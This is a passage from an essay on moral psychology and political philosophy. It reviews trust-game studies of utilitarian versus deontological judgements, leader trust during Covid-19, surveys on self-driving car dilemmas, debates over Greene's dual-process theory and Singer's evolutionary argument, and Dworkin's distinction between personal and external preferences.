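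A utilitarian can attribute the 2.2 to an uneven scale, on which going from 8 to 10 is worth only about 9 if going from 2 to 4 is worth 100. Layard and Oparina's respondents gave happy people much more weight than that, so their answers alone don't show that they reject the utilitarian sum. The extra aversion in choices for society is harder for a utilitarian to explain. It may be a concern for fairness, but Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful with other people's lives than with their own, or unsure what others would want. Asking participants to gamble on behalf of one other person would help separate these explanations, because it would involve the same responsibility for others but no inequality.

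## Do people want neighbours and leaders to reason this way?

In surveys about spending, people say what they would choose themselves. A public standard must also be one they will tolerate in others. Someone who adds up well-being on a questionnaire may not want a friend or a president who does the same.

### Lending money to someone who would push

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested this with small sums of money in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. American participants learned what another person had said about a moral dilemma, such as whether the bystander in Footbridge should push the man, and then played a trust game with that person. The participant could send the partner any part of a sum of money. The researchers multiplied the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to give back, so sending a lot made sense only if the partner was likely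 to be fair.

| What the partner had judged | Sent to a partner who rejected the killing | Sent to a partner who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 59% | 40% |
| Trap door | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 53% | 59% |
| Wounded soldier | 51% | 64% |

Of the 219 participants in the first Footbridge experiment, 80 per cent said they would rather play with the partner who refused to push. Participants who would have pushed the man themselves sent about the same amount to both partners, so people were not simply favouring those who agreed with them.

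Some of the distrust seems to come from a dislike of violence. When the bystander could drop the man through a trap door instead of pushing him, the gap shrank from 23 points to 11. In Switch, where the death is a side effect, the small difference could easily be due to chance. A larger experiment with 740 people and real money also found a clear gap in Footbridge and none in Switch.

In the soldier dilemma, a wounded soldier is caught in a trap, and the enemy will torture him to death. He begs his leader not to leave him behind, and the leader can stab him to spare him the torture. The partner who said that killing is always wrong received less in this case. In a follow-up experiment with 454 people, the soldier asked either to die or to be left alive, and participants put more trust in partners who sided with his wishes. It made no clear difference whether those partners talked about suffering,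 duty or a ban on killing. People apparently want to deal with someone who will respect their wishes, even if that means breaking a rule.

People may also want someone they can predict. Piper worried about utilitarian promises because a benevolent person might always find a better use for the car he had promised to lend. *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports six studies in which others saw people who would sacrifice one person to save several as less predictable and less moral. The result also held among the Dani, a people of western New Guinea.

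Everett and colleagues warn that they measured reputations, not conduct, so their results don't show whether the distrust is deserved. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports a trust game, again with real money, that measured both. Participants put more trust in partners who rejected the trap-door killing, but those partners were no more trustworthy than the others. According to Capraro, Sippel and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), participants sent an average of 69.2 per cent to partners who rejected the killing and 57.7 per cent to the others. The original paper also cites an experiment in which people who rejected such killings were more cooperative in a four-player game, so their good reputation may be partly deserved.

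### Trusting people who agree

In FORRT's online atlas of replications, the entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists one successful repetition of the 2016 experiments, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets in 2017. In 2023 they were much less sure of the general conclusion.

In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) used a story much like Foot's hospital gas case. Gas is leaking into a room of patients who can't be moved, and a doctor can have it vented into a room where a single soldier stands guard. The researchers wrote 32 versions, varying details such as the number of patients and whether the gas was deadly. Each participant played eight trust games with partners whose answers they had seen, and also said what they would do themselves.

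In these games, people placed more trust in partners who shared their view. Participants who favoured venting the gas sent 2.7 more credits out of ten to a partner who agreed than to one who didn't. Those who opposed it also sent more to a partner who agreed with them, by about 1.5 credits. Most participants favoured venting the gas, so utilitarian partners received more trust overall. The details of the story affected trust much less than agreement did.

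The main analysis covers only 930 of the 1,400 people recruited, mostly because 425 failed a question about the game that the researchers admit may have been confusing. The results were nearly the same with everyone included. An earlier pilot with 272 people found the same loyalty among those who would push the man in Footbridge, whereas the 2016 experiments mostly did not. People in the pilot also trusted a partner more if that partner would flood a small town to save a larger one.

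If agreement matters this much, people distrust utilitarians partly because most people disagree with them. A minister who defends a sacrifice that most people already accept may lose little trust.

### A worse friend but a better president

Utilitarianism can require equal concern for everyone as well as harm to some people, and equal concern can also make someone a disappointing friend. In the first experiment in Everett, Faber and colleagues' *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018), 192 people read about a woman who had to choose between helping a relative and helping strangers. In one story, Janet could spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who had lost theirs in a flood. In the other, Susan could spend a $2,000 prize on repairing her grandson's car or on mosquito nets. Participants rated how good the woman would be in several roles, from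 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good).

| Role | Helped her relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| President of the United States | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought her equally moral either way, but far less loyal if she helped the strangers. This is close to Goodin's view that being impersonal is a fault in a friend and a virtue in an official. Across all four experiments (2,086 participants), people preferred the woman who showed partiality as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader.

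Goodin also thought that serving the public good sometimes requires officials to do things that would normally be wrong. The experiments give him less support on this point, because people who endorsed harming someone for the greater good were less popular across a range of roles. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people associate refusing such harm with warmth and accepting it with competence. During the pandemic, people still viewed leaders who endorsed such harm less favourably, even though competence might be expected to count for more in a leader.

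### Leaders in the pandemic

In November and December 2020, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries and showed them leaders taking sides in five disputes about Covid-19 (*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, 2021).

| Dispute | The utilitarian leader | The other leader |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown (harm) | Consider reopening, because long restrictions do more damage to overall well-being | Stay closed to protect the most vulnerable |
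| Ventilators (harm) | Put younger and healthier patients first | Give everyone equal access |
| Tracing (harm) | Make people carry tracking devices | Leave it to each person |
| Medicine (beneficence) | Send a new treatment wherever it does the most good | Treat the country's own citizens first |
| Protective equipment (beneficence) | Send it wherever it does the most good | Protect the country's own citizens first |

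Participants rated their trust in a leader on a scale from 1 to 7. In the three disputes about harm, utilitarian leaders averaged 3.35 and non-utilitarian leaders 4.95. In the two about beneficence, utilitarian leaders averaged 4.51 and non-utilitarian leaders 3.98. This pattern held in every country, though it was weakest in Israel, South Korea and China.

Participants also voted for one of two leaders to take charge of $87.89 that other people had given to UNICEF. The winner could keep some of the money. Only 28 per cent voted for the utilitarian in the disputes about harm, compared with 60 per cent in the disputes about beneficence. The leader who would put younger patients first for ventilators did worst, with 15 per cent.

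The harm results are more secure than the beneficence results. When the researchers allowed for participants' backgrounds and their own opinions on each policy, the estimated votes for the utilitarian were 21 and 50 per cent. Caring about foreigners then won a leader higher ratings but no extra votes. UNICEF may also have been a favourable choice of charity, since a leader who wants to send medicine abroad seems a natural person to trust with money for the world's children. (Nearly half the participants failed a comprehension question about the vote, but including them changed little.)

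The Lockdown dispute is also an odd test of utilitarianism. A utilitarian would reopen the schools only if she thought closing them did more harm than good, and in 2020 many utilitarians could reasonably have thought the opposite. Participants were reacting to a leader who talked about trade-offs, whether or not a utilitarian calculation would have supported her position.

### The right car for other people

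People can also approve of a rule while hoping it will apply to someone else. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys in the United States about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

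In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else, such as a family member. Even with a family member on board, they rated the sacrifice on the moral side of the scale. But on a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 19 for one that would minimise deaths and 50 for one that would protect its passengers.

Harsanyi's impartial chooser would want the car to sacrifice its passenger. If she had an equal chance of being any of the eleven people in the first survey's example, she would have a ten in eleven chance of dying if the car protected its passenger and a one in eleven chance if it didn't. But a buyer knows that she will be the passenger in her own car. She benefits if that car protects her, and she also benefits if other people's cars sacrifice their passengers to spare her when she is crossing a road. Bonnefon and colleagues call this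 a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others.

The usual remedy for free-riding is a law that binds everyone. Someone who would never donate money to the government can still vote for a tax. But respondents mostly opposed a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, and in the sixth survey their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Free-riding doesn't explain this opposition, because the law would have stopped everyone else from free-riding too. Respondents may have distrusted the government, or thought that a parent has a duty to protect the child in the back seat, which a deontologist would not call a selfish reason.

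A utilitarian regulator might therefore decide against a utilitarian law. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and that requiring them to sacrifice passengers to save more people would prevent another ten a year. If the law put buyers off and delayed the cars by a year, 10,000 people would die who could have been saved, and the law would take a thousand years to save that many. The regulator could explain this reasoning publicly.

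Later studies also found a gap, though not always such a wide one. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China and found that they wanted different things from cars in general than from a car they might buy. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier work in which people who took the passenger's point of view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still chose to sacrifice the passenger. Researchers cited in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* suggested that the gap might close if people considered both points of view before answering.

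### What people think others will accept

What people say about a sacrifice may also depend on what they expect others to think of them. In the experiments reported in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, participants, especially Chinese participants, thought others were more likely to approve of a sacrifice than they themselves were to make it.

The 94 English and 94 Chinese participants made similar estimates of other people's approval, so the wider gap came from the Chinese participants' greater reluctance to act. Whether the trolley in the dilemmas would kill people or injure them made no detectable difference in either group.

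Xinyu Jiang and Nigel Harvey, who ran the experiments, suggest that people like to think of themselves as more principled than others because refusing to harm someone looks trustworthy. They also suggest that Chinese participants worried more about disapproval. This would fit the finding that approval of sacrifice is lower where relationships are hard to replace. But the Chinese participants were also younger, with an average age of 27 compared with 40, and more of them were women.

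Participants were not asked whether they themselves found the sacrifice acceptable. Someone can approve of an act yet know that she could never do it, so the gap doesn't prove that people overestimate how utilitarian their neighbours are.

### Is the whole standard at fault, or one half of it?

This evidence could mean that utilitarianism is unsuitable as a public standard, because people have to rely on one another and won't rely on someone who might sacrifice them. It could also mean that people object only to instrumental harm, since leaders who cared about everyone equally were, if anything, trusted more.

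The second reading fits the evidence about leaders better, but it gives utilitarians little support. A utilitarian has to accept both equal concern for everyone and sacrificing some people when that does more good, however unpopular one of these is. A society that praised equal concern but forbade sacrificing anyone would be using a standard closer to Ross's, which includes a duty to do good and a stricter duty not to injure.

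The unpopular half, called "instrumental harm", also includes choices that don't use anyone as a means. A doctor who gives the last ventilator to the younger of two patients is choosing whom to help, like Foot's doctor with the scarce drug. Her reasoning resembles that behind quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to ration treatment. If voters distrust leaders who reason this way, they distrust a part of utilitarianism that governments already use.

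A follower of Hare could reply that a sensible utilitarian would sincerely refuse to push the man. The soldier experiment suggests that this might reassure people, since participants there cared more about what a partner would do than about why. But no participant in these experiments met a utilitarian who kept firm rules against sacrificing people and openly justified them by their good effects. Some people might find her as reliable as anyone else, while others might wonder when she would decide that the rules had stopped working.

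Bostyn and colleagues' results give another reason for hope, since they suggest that the distrust might fade if more people came to agree. Agreement seems possible on ventilators, where a hospital could publish its rule and argue for it before anyone falls ill. It seems less likely on Footbridge, where most professional philosophers also reject pushing the man.

Leaders may be tempted to keep quiet about moral dilemmas. Everett and colleagues advise them to think carefully before commenting on dilemmas they have no power to settle, because an unpopular answer could make people ignore their advice on other matters. This is reasonable for a mayor with no say over who gets ventilators. But a health minister who makes that decision and hides her reasoning would be practising the secrecy Sidgwick allowed, and patients who found out would have good reason to stop trusting her.

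## Should public opinion count for or against it?

Most people reject parts of utilitarianism, and many distrust those who act on it. This might be a reason to think the theory is false, or a reason not to use it as a shared standard even if it is true, since officials owe citizens an explanation they can take seriously.

### Moral judgements as evidence

Philosophers who treat people's judgements as evidence for or against a moral theory mostly follow Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her judgements about cases and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and repeats this until her principles and judgements are consistent. For example, utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should kill his visitor. Someone drawn to the theory could give it up, add a rule against killing, or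 accept that the surgeon should kill him.

Rawls counted only considered judgements as evidence, meaning those people make calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from the answer. Someone who clicks through three trolley cases on a website may not be making judgements of this kind, so a poll is at best raw material for the method. The philosopher Norman Daniels defended a "wide" version of the method, in which people also consider other relevant arguments and scientific findings about where their judgements come from.

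Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, objects that the method treats moral judgements like scientific observations. A scientific theory has to explain the observations, but a moral theory doesn't have to explain why people think as they do about suicide or abortion. The explanation may simply be that Christianity dominated their society for nearly 2,000 years. Singer thinks a moral theory could contradict all our ordinary judgements and still be better than its rivals. He doesn't object to the wide version if it allows for this, but he thinks that makes it almost vacuous.

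That seems too harsh, because the wide version still requires a reason for giving up each judgement. Singer offers a reason for giving up the judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge.

### The argument from evolution

Singer's argument, which draws on Greene's research, runs roughly as follows:

1. People who judge that it is wrong to push the man are mostly following a quick emotional reaction against close-up violence.
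2. They have this reaction because, for most of human evolution, people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling.
3. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only became possible in the past two centuries.
4. So the reaction is not good evidence that pushing the man is wrong.
5. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one does not come from a reaction of this kind.
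6. So when the two conflict, people should go by the number of deaths.

Singer explains other parts of common-sense morality in a similar way. Natural selection favoured parents who cared more for their own children than for strangers. Monkeys pick parasites off one another and may attack a monkey that doesn't return the favour. Singer thinks human ideas of fairness, cheating and deserved punishment could have grown out of such habits. He claims only that the popularity of these attitudes does little to support them, not that they are wrong because they evolved.

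### Greene's two processes

This argument's claims about emotion come from Greene's dual-process theory. According to the theory, automatic emotional reactions typically produce deontological judgements, while controlled reasoning about harms and benefits typically produces utilitarian ones. Switch provokes no strong emotional reaction, so most people choose fewer deaths, but in Footbridge the emotional reaction usually overrides the reasoning.

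In 2001, Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people considering moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active in "personal" cases like Footbridge, and areas associated with working memory were more active in "impersonal" ones like Switch. People who approved of personal harms took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer, compared with 5.0 for those who disapproved, perhaps because they needed time to overcome a reaction.

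The difference in response times was misleading. Some of the stories were hardly dilemmas, such as one about an architect who could push his hated boss off a building, and nearly everyone quickly rejected the actions they proposed. Without these stories, there was no reliable difference. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, accepts that these response times do not support his theory. He points instead to a 2008 experiment in which a distracting task slowed utilitarian judgements but not deontological ones. However, the task did not make utilitarian judgements less common.

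Studies of patients provide better evidence. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, describe people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that brings emotion into decisions. These patients often do well on intelligence tests, but they are unusually willing to push the man. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which seems to help people predict the results of their actions, mostly give fewer utilitarian answers than other people.

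Later experiments with healthy people cast doubt on the idea that utilitarian judgements need more thought. Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, asked participants to answer first under time pressure while distracted by a memory task, and then again after as much thought as they liked. In more than 70 per cent of cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had been too.

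More thought can make people less utilitarian. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, tested 119 female students in Japan on the standard trolley case. The share of utilitarian answers was 52.9 per cent when they judged intuitively, 43.7 per cent when they deliberated and 37.0 per cent after a group discussion. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, people under heavy mental load were more likely to choose the utilitarian option in dilemmas about taking action. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

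*On the Wrong Track* suggests another explanation for the early brain scans. In dilemmas like Footbridge, the utilitarian answer is usually counterintuitive. The researchers added cases in which the deontological answer was counterintuitive, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. People who refused to lie showed brain activity very similar to that of people who would push the man. The scans therefore seem to have detected people going against their first instinct, whether their answer was utilitarian or deontological.

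Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that these experiments could not have disproved the theory, because researchers assume that anyone who chooses to save more people has reasoned like a utilitarian. If half the participants turn the trolley, that half may have reasoned like utilitarians, or all the participants may have guessed.

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) now accepts that there is a compelling case against seeing moral judgement as a contest between fast and slow processes. He thinks the studies of patients still show distinct emotional and rational responses, which seems reasonable. But if many people see at once that five deaths are worse than one, a utilitarian can't claim that this judgement deserves more trust because it took more thought.

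### What can brain research prove about ethics?

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Berker argues that the science would not settle the moral question even if Greene's theory were correct. Utilitarians can't dismiss deontological judgements as unreliable just because they are emotional or evolved, since emotions may help people notice what matters, and the ability to do arithmetic presumably has an evolutionary basis too. A better argument is that deontological judgements respond to something morally irrelevant, such as how close the killer is to the victim. But the claim that closeness is irrelevant is a moral premise that no brain scan can support, and the argument would work equally well if the judgements involved no emotion.

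Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise, but denies that this makes the science useless. Suppose researchers find that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death-penalty cases. Anyone who thinks race should be irrelevant can then conclude that some of these decisions are unfair. That conclusion depends on both the moral premise and the research.

He thinks the same is true of personal force. In one of his experiments, 59 per cent approved of dropping the man through a trap door, but only 31 per cent approved of pushing him. Caviola and Greene imagine a friend who calls from the footbridge for advice. Nobody would ask whether the friend had to push the man by hand or could use a switch.

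This is a good answer to Berker's complaint that the science adds nothing to the argument. But it shows only that people should judge the push and the trap door alike, and they could do so by rejecting both. The 45-country study found that people also object to using a death as the means of saving others. Many deontologists think that whether a death is used this way does matter morally, so a utilitarian needs a separate argument against them. Personal force is also not involved in Ross's example of a broken promise.

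Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues more broadly that automatic reactions can be reliable only if genes, culture or personal experience have supplied the information behind them. None of these has had a chance to do so for unfamiliar moral problems, so he thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people's instincts about them were reliably good. According to Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, he concludes that people facing such problems should trust their consequentialist judgements more than their deontological ones.

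This is sensible advice for a minister who feels disgusted by a new medical technique. But calculations about unfamiliar problems can also go badly wrong, because nobody has seen the results before. Promises are very familiar, so Greene's argument gives people no reason to distrust their reluctance to break one.

### Did impartial concern evolve too?

Critics reply that if evolution discredits the reaction to pushing, it may also discredit the utilitarian's own starting points. Singer thinks impartial concern escapes this objection, because natural selection is unlikely to have favoured creatures that cared equally about strangers. In his view, the judgement that one death is less tragic than five is a "rational intuition", like Sidgwick's axiom that nobody's good matters more than anybody else's from the point of view of the universe.

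But besides impartiality, utilitarians need the claim that suffering is bad, and evolution explains very well why animals hate pain. A utilitarian can reply that anyone in agony knows directly that it is bad, however humans came to feel it. This is plausible, but a deontologist can say something similar about betraying a friend.

Culture raises the same difficulty. Singer distrusts judgements that come from Christianity, but the philosopher Folke Tersman points out that many principles Singer wants to keep also belong to the Christian heritage. A Christian origin can't discredit opposition to suicide without also discrediting concern for strangers, so people have to judge both beliefs on their merits.

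The argument from evolution is therefore a reason to be cautious about some popular judgements, but not to ignore them all. It has little force against the public's preference for a fairer share over a larger total, since comparing columns of health scores is very different from pushing a man off a bridge. Caviola and Greene suggest that people who favour the worse off may be confusing well-being with money. That is a fair objection to some arguments for prioritarianism, but less so to surveys that ask about years of healthy life. Even if Gibbard was right about how the sense of fair shares evolved, a utilitarian would still have to explain why this origin makes that sense mistaken.

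### Reasons that citizens could accept

Governments use standards to justify taxes, prisons and compulsory medical treatment, including to people who reject those standards. Many liberal philosophers think this limits which standards a government may use. Their argument, which resembles Rawls's, runs as follows:

1. A government may coerce people only if it can justify doing so to them as free and equal citizens.
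2. It can do this only with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.
3. Some reasonable citizens could not accept that a larger total is enough to justify their own loss.
4. So a government may not coerce people on utilitarian grounds alone.

Surveys are relevant to the third premise but can't establish it, because they show what people do accept, while the argument is about what people could accept if they were reasonable. If actual acceptance were the test, one stubborn taxpayer could veto a tax, and racists could veto equal rights. Still, most of the careful respondents in the Dutch survey wanted a fairer share of health, and it would be hard to call people unreasonable for wanting that.

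A utilitarian can reply that reasonable people also reject every rival theory, and that some reject the second premise of this argument. She can add that a government may also harm people by doing nothing. Suppose some parents reasonably object to compulsory measles vaccination. If the government does not require it, other people's children may die, and the government owes those families a justification as well.

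A liberal can answer that people with very different moral views want to protect children from measles, so the government can defend vaccination without relying on utilitarianism. Governments can often defend utilitarian policies in this way, so the argument rules out only those whose sole justification is greater total well-being, such as breaking a promise about pensions for a small net gain.

### Bentham's unpublished essay

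A standard that had to match existing opinion would be of little use to reformers. In about 1785, when men in England could hang for having sex with each other, Bentham wrote an essay arguing that it should not be a crime. He found no good evidence for the harms people attributed to it, including that it weakened men, reduced the population and led husbands to neglect their wives. He concluded that people wanted to punish these men mainly because they found them disgusting, and that disliking a man's taste was not a good enough reason to destroy him.

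Bentham never published the essay, and it did not appear in full until 1978. Parliament had abolished the death penalty for this offence in 1861. In 1967 it legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales. Even in 1987, almost two-thirds of respondents to the British Social Attitudes survey said that sex between adults of the same sex was always wrong.

Public hostility was poor evidence that Bentham was mistaken. Kahane and colleagues observe that utilitarians have always been a tiny minority, but have been leading figures in campaigns against sexism and racism and influential supporters of sexual liberty. This record is impressive, though unpopular proposals that later won are easier to remember than those that failed. Kahane and colleagues also describe how disability activists stopped Singer from addressing a student group in Canada in March 2017 because he supports killing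 some severely disabled babies. Bentham's success does not show that Singer is right about this.

The example doesn't count against the liberal argument about coercion either, because a liberal would also have condemned the law. The men who faced death under it could reasonably have rejected disgust as a justification. A liberal could have reached this conclusion more easily than some utilitarians, who would first have had to decide whether to include the public's disgust in the sum.

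### Should a preference for fairness go into the sum?

If well-being is the satisfaction of desires, a utilitarian government has some reason to give people whatever they want, including what they want for others. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people have. He argued that a utilitarian calculation treats people as equals only if it leaves out external preferences.

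One of Dworkin's examples is a choice between building a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 would never use either building, but want the pool because they admire athletes. If all these preferences are equally strong, the theatre wins by 50 to 40 on personal preferences, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 once these external preferences are counted too. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own.

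The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed. He argued that each of the 20 admirers has one preference, which the official counts once, and that ignoring those preferences would give the admirers less weight than everyone else. Hart seems right about the pool, but that example is unusually harmless. It is much harder to defend counting a white majority's wish to keep black students out of a law school, another case Dworkin discussed.

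Leaving out external preferences would solve that problem, but it would also remove most of the public's concern for fairness. Suppose a government must choose between policies that give three people well-being scores of 9, 9, 2 or 6, 6, 6, and 1,000 other citizens want the equal policy. If satisfying each citizen's preference adds 0.01 points, the equal policy gains 10 points and wins by 28 to 20. Under Dworkin's rule, the government would ignore these preferences and choose 9, 9, 2. But if it counts them, it must also count the preferences of 1,000 citizens who want the third person to have less because they despise her religion.

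A utilitarian who defines well-being as pleasure has less of a problem here. She counts only how people feel about a policy, and most people may never hear of it. But if a bigot does hear of it, his distress counts as much as anyone else's.

Harsanyi proposed excluding only hostile preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it cannot require anyone to help people act on ill will. This rule would count a wish for fairness but not a wish to harm a minority. It is probably the most attractive of these options, although officials would have to decide which preferences are hostile, and people rarely describe their own preferences as hostile.

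Utilitarians who count the public's preference may also misunderstand it. Dworkin later imagined people who love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. He thought utilitarians could not add this preference to the sum, because it contradicts their principle that everyone counts equally. Citizens who want the worst off to count for more have a much better reason than Sarah's admirers, but they too are proposing a different way of adding up well-being, rather than asking the government to give them 0.01 points of satisfaction.

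A minister who takes the proposal seriously has to ask whether it is right. If she decides it is, she should become a prioritarian. If not, she may still have good utilitarian reasons to let voters decide, since officials make mistakes and people are more likely to obey laws they had a say in. She could then give extra weight to the worst off because voters chose that policy, while still arguing that they were mistaken.
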